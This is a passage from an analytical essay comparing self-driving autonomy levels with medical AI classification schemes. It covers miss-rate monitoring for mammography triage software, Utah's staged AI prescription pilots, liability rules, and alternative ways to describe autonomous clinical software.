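The same arithmetic applies to cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, estimated that automated vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. The benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than this benchmark. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. When the report was published, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to GlobalSpec.

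Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove self-driving cars safe before release. A safety researcher replied in the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that nobody would put a car on the road without good reason to trust its design, so it is more realistic to ask how much the test miles add to that confidence.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for the general driving population and 90% fewer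 than for drivers of the newest cars.

This is strong evidence that the taxis injure fewer people on the roads they use, but the evidence on deaths is weaker. By Waymo's count, the taxis had about 3 serious crashes through March 2026, 47 fewer than human drivers would have had, but that category combines deaths with serious injuries. At RAND's benchmark death rate, 270 million miles would bring only about three deaths, too few to measure an improvement precisely. The taxis also drive only on city roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so the figures apply to that operational design domain.

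Waymo could learn about the safety of its cars without waiting for deaths. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an analysis of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles that already found 80% fewer crashes with injuries. Minor crashes are common and come to light quickly, so they provide early evidence about the rarer, worse ones. Cancer screening has no good equivalent, because a missed cancer that would have been easy to treat goes just as unnoticed as a deadly one.

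### When the miss rate rises after approval

Evidence gathered before approval shows how the software performs under test conditions. Suppose a programme screens 20,000 women a year, 120 of whom have cancer, and its software misses 1% of the cancers. If the programme then buys new mammography machines and the miss rate rises to 3%, the expected number of missed cancers rises from 1.2 to 3.6 a year.

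The numbers are so small that chance can easily hide the change. The programme could investigate whenever the year's misses reach a chosen threshold, but none works well.

| Misses in a year that trigger an alarm | Chance of a false alarm at a 1% miss rate | Chance of catching the rise to 3% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 34% | 87% |
| 3 | 12% | 70% |
| 4 | 3% | 49% |
| 5 | 1% | 29% |

An alarm set to go off at four misses rarely does so without cause, but it detects a tripled miss rate less than half the time. With a threshold of two, it usually detects the increase but gives a false alarm about every three years.

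These percentages also assume that the programme has found every miss by the end of the year. If missed cancers surfaced at the same pace as the interval cancers in Subelack and colleagues' study, only about 15% of the year's misses would be known by then, which is on average about half a case out of 3.6.

Pooling data makes faults that affect every programme much easier to detect. Ten such programmes using the same software would together average 12 misses a year at the original rate and 36 at the higher one. Once all the misses were known, an alarm set at 20 would almost certainly detect the rise, with a 2% chance of a false alarm. But if only one of the ten programmes had bought the new machines, the average total would be 14.4, and the alarm would go off less than one time in ten.

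### Signals that arrive sooner

Since the true count comes so late, programmes need substitutes that they can measure now.

| Substitute | Time to a useful signal | What it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distribution of the software's scores | Days to weeks | A change that affects many scans |
| Log of equipment and software changes | Immediate | A likely cause of trouble, before any harm |
| Share of scans flagged | Days to weeks | A threshold that no longer suits the scores |
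| Second reading of some cleared scans | Weeks to years | Missed cancers that a radiologist can see |

The first three work well for large changes. The programme in the example screens about 385 women a week. If the software normally clears 40% of them, or 154, chance will seldom move the weekly figure by more than 20. If the new machines made the software clear half the scans instead, the figure would rise to about 192, and staff could investigate within a week or two. Tracking the full distribution of scores reveals more than tracking the share flagged, because the distribution can change while the number of scores above the threshold stays the same.

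A fault that affects only scans with cancer is much harder to detect. If the miss rate rises from 1% to 3%, the software clears 2.4 more women with cancer a year, among about 8,000 cleared scans. That increase won't show up in any overall figure or in the number of cancers found, since a programme expected to find 120 a year will often find 10 more or fewer by chance.

Radiologists can look for errors directly by rereading a sample of the cleared scans. If they reread a random tenth, they would read about 800 scans a year, which at the higher miss rate would contain an average of 0.36 missed cancers. If they found 70% of these, as radiologists did in the clinic in Evans and colleagues' study, they would discover about one miss every four years. Rereading every cleared scan would find more, but then the software would save no work. The programme could instead concentrate on scans that scored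 just below the threshold. These would probably contain more cancers, but the sample would leave out cancers that the software had scored well below the threshold.

Another useful check is to run the software on a fixed set of old cancer scans after every update. With 300 scans, a rise in the miss rate from 1% to 3% would mean about nine misses instead of three, and the result would be available the same day. This check would not detect a problem with new mammography machines, though, because the scans came from older machines.

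Vara combines several of these signals in ATMON, the monitoring system behind its certificate. According to the company, ATMON tracks each site's operating point, changes in mammography hardware, system health, daily performance signals, and cancer detection and recall rates. If these move outside defined limits, radiologists go back to reading every scan at that site. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* reports that Vara is offering ATMON to all its customers, including those that don't let the software clear scans.

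Automatic reversion is a good design because it limits how long a large fault can continue. Vara's announcement does not state the limits or how large a rise in missed cancers would trigger a reversion. The company has far more data than any single programme. It says it handles more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany, which at 0.6% prevalence would include about 18,000 cancers a year.

While radiologists still read all those scans, each cancer they find can be used to check whether the software would have cleared that scan. This check is no longer possible for scans the software clears alone. From then on, ATMON's cancer detection rate can include only cancers from examinations that a radiologist read. Vara could continue the check by having radiologists read every scan at some sites, but this would not reveal a fault that occurred only at other sites.

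### What regulators ask for

The United States and the European Union expect companies to monitor their products after release, but mostly let them choose how. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. For companies that rely on performance monitoring to control a risk, the agency recommended describing in the application how they would collect data, detect changes and respond. In September 2025, it asked the public for practical ways to measure performance in real use, including how to detect gradual deterioration. Neither document is binding.

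European law has stricter reporting rules. Makers of Class IIb devices, which include Vara's and Oxipit's products, must collect data on how the devices are used and update a safety report at least once a year. They must also report a serious incident no more than 15 days after becoming aware of it. For a missed cancer, that could be two years after the scan, and the company may never find out if no one connects the cancer to the software.

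The EU's AI Act also requires a monitoring plan and human oversight for high-risk systems, although these duties will not apply to medical devices before August 2027. Vara interprets the Act as requiring a human to stay "on the loop" and presents ATMON as the way to achieve this. This interpretation is plausible because the Act requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively but does not require them to check each result. None of these rules sets a maximum miss rate or a minimum number of diseased patients.

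### Earning autonomy by case count in Utah

Utah is trying a simpler approach that loosens oversight as the number of patients grows. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles with a phone. The system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and does not cover severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

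ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation to a clinician | None given |

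To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval. Accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as covering about the next 500 patients, which would put its end nearer the 600th patient.

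Utah used larger numbers in an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The advocacy group Public Citizen objects to such designs in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

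Five hundred patients are enough to reveal common problems. If none of them has a serious adverse event, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true rate at 0.6%, or 1 in 167. But a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing among 500. The first two stages could also be over in 12 weeks, so harm that takes longer to appear, perhaps from a skin cancer that resembles a stubborn pimple, would not count against the software.

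The software could meet the 95% target by agreeing with physicians in 95 of the first 100 cases, yet have a true agreement rate of only about 90%. Agreement also doesn't prove that a prescription is right, because the physicians may see the same photographs as the software and make the same mistake.

Acne is nevertheless a sensible place to start. The drugs are low-risk, and patients check in every week, so the company soon learns if a treatment isn't working and can pass the patient to a clinician. KSL also reports that Nolla tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand and must send the state monthly reports. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and forbids it to disclaim liability for physical harm in its terms of service. Federal law is less settled. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology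 that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that the pilot raises the question of whether the software is a medical device that needs FDA review.

The same stages would work badly for breast screening. If 0.6% of women screened have cancer, the first 100 would more likely than not include nobody with cancer, and the first 500 would include about three. Radiologists in MASAI's standard group recalled only 2% of women, so software that labelled every mammogram normal would match their decisions 98% of the time and meet the 95% target.

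## Which parts of the analogy survive, and what could replace the rest?

Autonomy levels are still useful in medicine for describing who does the work, but they leave out much of what a hospital needs to know. They don't describe how well the work is done, so software that labelled every mammogram normal could count as highly autonomous.

### What the levels do well

Assigning a level to a system requires the company to say who responds when the system reaches a limit, so a hospital that cannot name that person finds the problem before any patient is harmed. The company must also limit its claim of autonomy to a domain. If it says its software reads X-rays by itself, it must specify which X-rays and from which patients.

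The levels also provide a shared vocabulary. A member of the SAE committee responsible for J3016 told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that the standard is a convention that "could be other than it is", but is comprehensive and internally coherent. The member added that critics could not even have these arguments without its language. This is a fair reply. For example, the terms "fallback" and "minimal risk condition" make it much easier to explain the difference between a deferred mammogram and a deferred stroke scan.

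But a convention helps only if people follow the same one. The committee member insisted that there is no such thing as "Level 2-Plus", and SAE worked with the International Organization for Standardization to standardize the industry's terms. No single body maintains the medical scales, so a "conditional" level can mean that a radiologist checked the report on one scale and that nobody did on another. Even a coherent set of categories may also not suit a different task.

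### Objections from within driving

One objection is that the 2016 edition of the standard assumed that if the user of a Level 3 car ignored the request to intervene, the system would switch itself off after an appropriate time, leaving nobody in control. A safer car would keep driving until the user took over, and stop if they never did.

Suppose the user takes over with probability *p*. Let *a* be the benefit of a successful takeover, *b* the benefit of an automatic stop, and *c* the cost of a car that nobody controls. The expected values are:

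Car that switches off: *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*

Car that stops itself: *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

The second car is better by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*), which is positive unless every user responds. But it didn't fit the 2016 levels, because at Level 3 the user performed the fallback and at Level 4 the system could not rely on the user at all. The 2014 edition had put such a car at its Level 4. The United Nations regulation now requires this design. A medical Level 3 has the same gap if it requires a clinician on standby but doesn't specify what happens to a scan that the clinician never opens.

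Other critics object to numbered levels in general. The numbers lead people to assume that a higher level is better, although SAE International says otherwise. People also assume that automation always means handing over some human work. But the screening programme that used software as an extra reader found more cancers without handing over any of the radiologists' work. A hospital that saw this as an early step towards Level 4 would misunderstand why it worked.

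A single level can also cover very different systems. A driverless taxi in Phoenix and a slow shuttle on its own track may both be Level 4, as may software that clears mammograms and software that reports the position of a feeding tube. Critics therefore recommend describing the conditions in which a system works instead of how autonomous it is.

One product can also do several jobs, so SAE International assigns a level to each feature of a car rather than to the whole car. Shujaat likewise classifies dental tasks rather than devices. The same approach helps with the breast-screening software in Leibig and colleagues' study, which cleared low-scoring scans and warned radiologists about high-scoring ones. Clearing scans resembles Level 4, while a warning feature in a car would be Level 0.

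### Who answers for an error?

Dividing up the roles helps medicine most with legal responsibility, which SAE International kept out of its levels. The division still makes sense when an error takes two years to surface, as long as somebody recorded who did what.

When a clinician supervises the software, the clinician or hospital is usually held responsible for a mistake. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that this is the case in most US states. Contracts can reinforce this. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama wrongful death case in which the developer of a tool that screens for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

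Overruling the software may not protect a doctor either. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that researchers found such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If so, doctors have a legal reason to go along with the software in addition to any automation bias, which makes their supervision a weaker safeguard.

In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they use as intended injures a patient. It would hold hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harmful errors by products they require doctors to use. Its framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which can shift the cost of a claim from one party to another, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when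 clinical AI harms patients*.

The AMA's *Augmented intelligence in health care* (2019) assigns liability to whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent the harm. This principle is sensible, even though the AMA represents doctors and so has an interest in moving liability away from them. For software that clears some mammograms and refers the rest, the principle might work as follows.

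| What went wrong | Who was best placed to prevent it |
| --- | --- |
| The software cleared a scan with a visible cancer, within its approved use | Developer |
| The hospital used the software on women with symptoms, against its certificate | Hospital |
| A radiologist read a referred scan and missed the cancer | Radiologist |
| A referred scan waited for weeks because nobody had time to read it | Hospital |

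Bitterman's group proposed a rule for the conditional level that separates the AI's errors from the backup clinician's. This rule covers the first and third rows but not the other two, in which the hospital is at fault. An Alabama-style licence would be harder to defend in the first row, because no doctor made a final decision about that scan.

Under the AMA's 2019 policy, developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and carry insurance. Some makers already agree. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, defines autonomous AI as AI that makes clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes medical liability. Their example is a system that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which is eye damage caused by diabetes, and gives a result that no physician interprets. Abramoff founded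 Digital Diagnostics, which welcomed the AMA's policy. Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions in Utah, has bought malpractice insurance, and Anderson told Newsweek's conference that this may signal more shared liability in the future.

A maker's willingness to accept liability is informative because it costs money, and the cost depends on prevalence. The software missed 6 cases among 39,766 cleared people in the screening programme and 300 among 28,300 in the hospital clinic. If half of the missed patients claimed successfully and received €200,000 on average, the maker would pay about €15 per person cleared in the screening programme and €1,060 in the clinic. *Valuing diagnostic AI* (Kirchhoff, Schieder and colleagues, 2025) suggests that software able to interpret chest X-rays reliably might be worth €10 to €18 per image under Germany's statutory insurance. A maker might be able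 to insure the software for screening if it charged a high enough fee, but it could hardly do so for the clinic.

Liability has a weakness, though, because a company pays only for errors that someone discovers and traces to its software. Two years after a scan, a patient's lawyer would need to know which version of the software read it, what score it gave and what threshold it used. A hospital that keeps only the result "normal" may be unable to show who was responsible, even if the contract is clear.

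### How other schemes would describe the same software

Several schemes could replace a single number modelled on the self-driving levels. They are easiest to compare on one case, the screening programme's software, which clears 40% of mammograms without a radiologist and refers the rest.

Bitterman's group started from the usual split between assistive and autonomous software and added three factors that affect risk: who monitors the patient's condition and responds, whether a backup decision-maker is expected and available, and how narrowly the developer has defined the medical field, health system and population. For the screening software, the answers would be that it decides on the cleared scans, those scans have no backup reader, and it works only in organised breast screening.

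This is more useful to a hospital than "Level 4", because it shows that nobody is there to catch a wrong clearance. Specifying the population also gives some idea of prevalence, and the group wanted developers to repeat the clinical evaluation for each new population. But "women attending screening" could mean a prevalence of 0.6% or 1.7%, depending on their ages and how long the programme follows them. The factors also omit how long a mistake would take to appear.

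The AMA's classes instead help to word the billing codes that American doctors use, and 43 codes now use them, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts software by its output. *Assistive* software provides clinically relevant data without calculating a score or drawing a conclusion. *Augmentative* software produces a clinically meaningful measure, such as a risk score. *Autonomous* software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion by itself. A mammography program could belong to any of the three classes, depending on whether it marks a suspicious spot, gives a risk score or issues a normal report.

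The autonomous class has three levels. At Level I, a physician must accept or reject the recommendation. At Level II, a physician has a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens. At Level III, the software starts the action and continues unless a physician intervenes.

The AMA's billing classes are far from the driving levels because a physician still has to judge every recommendation at Level I. This requirement also partly conflicts with the AMA's liability policy, under which a developer of "autonomous" software would have to answer for misdiagnoses even though a physician approved the result.

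The screening software is hard to place because these levels depend on an action, and clearing a scan usually leads to no action. If the programme immediately sends the woman a letter telling her to return in two years, Level III seems closest. If it holds the letter for a day so that a radiologist could stop it, the same software might be Level II. The delay would make little difference to her safety, because a normal result gives the radiologist no reason to look.

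The 2026 revision improved Level III. The earlier version, the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, required only that a physician take the initiative to contest the software's action. The new version requires physicians to review the software's performance, typically over many interventions. This suits screening better, because a reviewer can learn little from a single cleared scan. The AMA's inclusion of a class for autonomous software does not mean it approves of such software, since it adopted a policy in June 2026 that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker.

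Recent proposals report several dimensions separately. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses four for medical robots and the AI that guides them: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who sets goals, overrides the system and remains accountable. Wu and colleagues argue that a single label can hide differences between these. For the screening software, the robot entry would be empty, but the entry for human input would show that a result can reach a woman without anyone reading her scan. They also want studies to state what triggers a referral to a human and how often humans intervene, which would cover the undecided scans.

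*The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies a similar approach to 8,532 registered studies. It classifies autonomy separately from the software's clinical function and the stage of the evidence. A reader could then tell whether software clears scans in a simulation or in a clinic, which an autonomy level alone doesn't show.

| Scheme | Description of the screening software | Prevalence | Time to truth | Undecided scans |
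| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving-style level | Level 4 in organised screening | No | No | Only whether safety depends on a prompt human response |
| Bitterman's factors | Software decides, with no backup for cleared scans | Indirectly, through the population | No | Whether a backup reader is available |
| AMA classes | Autonomous, probably Level III | No | No | No |
| Shujaat's dental framework, adapted | High autonomy in a stated domain | As one way in which domains differ | No, but it includes reversibility | Yes, through escalation rules |
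| Wu and colleagues | Result goes out without human input | No | No | Yes, through referral triggers |
| *The Clinical Trial Pipeline* | Diagnostic software that acts without mandatory review | No | No | No |

Shujaat's framework comes closest to including time. It separates reversible actions, such as adjusting a plan for dental aligners, from irreversible ones, such as drilling into bone. But a wrong clearance is also reversible, and that helps the woman only if somebody notices the error in time.

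Some schemes add a dimension for a specific purpose. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* combines an AI's decision-making autonomy with its effect on the doctor-patient relationship to determine what a physician must tell the patient. For the screening software, this raises the question of whether women know that a radiologist might not look at their scans. Kirchhoff and colleagues, who list a company among their affiliations, score diagnostic AI from 1 to 5 on the complexity of the data, the disease and the clinical question, and on how much the AI contributes. They would link payment to these scores, so a developer could earn more by giving its software a larger role, even if that didn't make diagnosis safer.

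### What a fuller description would contain

A hospital could keep the useful parts of the levels and add the missing facts. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) suggests asking which errors are disproportionately dangerous and what evidence would justify the next step in autonomy. For the screening software, the most dangerous error is a missed cancer, because a radiologist checks every scan the software refers and can catch false alarms. A description might look like the following, in which the deadline and insurance arrangement are invented.

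| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Who reads a cleared scan | Nobody |
| Where the software may work | Organised screening of women without symptoms, on listed machines |
| Prevalence | 0.6%, counting cancers diagnosed within two years |
| Share of scans cleared | 40% |
| Cancers wrongly cleared | 6 of 600, or 1 in 6,600 normal results |
| Time to truth | Up to two years |
| Undecided scans | A radiologist reads them within five working days |
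| Who answers for a wrong clearance | The developer, who carries insurance |

The entry for missed cancers should also include its uncertainty. If 6 of 600 comes from a study, the true miss rate could be as high as about 2%, twice the observed rate.

Few people will read all eight rows of the full description, and a number is easier to remember, so the version on a patient's report should be short. Even there, "no radiologist has read this scan" would tell a family doctor more than "Level 4". The full description is for the hospital that buys the software and the regulator that approves it.

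A fuller description also goes out of date faster than a level. Changing the threshold, as Kelly and colleagues had to do in London, alters the share of scans cleared and possibly the number of missed cancers. Each description therefore needs a date, the software version and the threshold in use.
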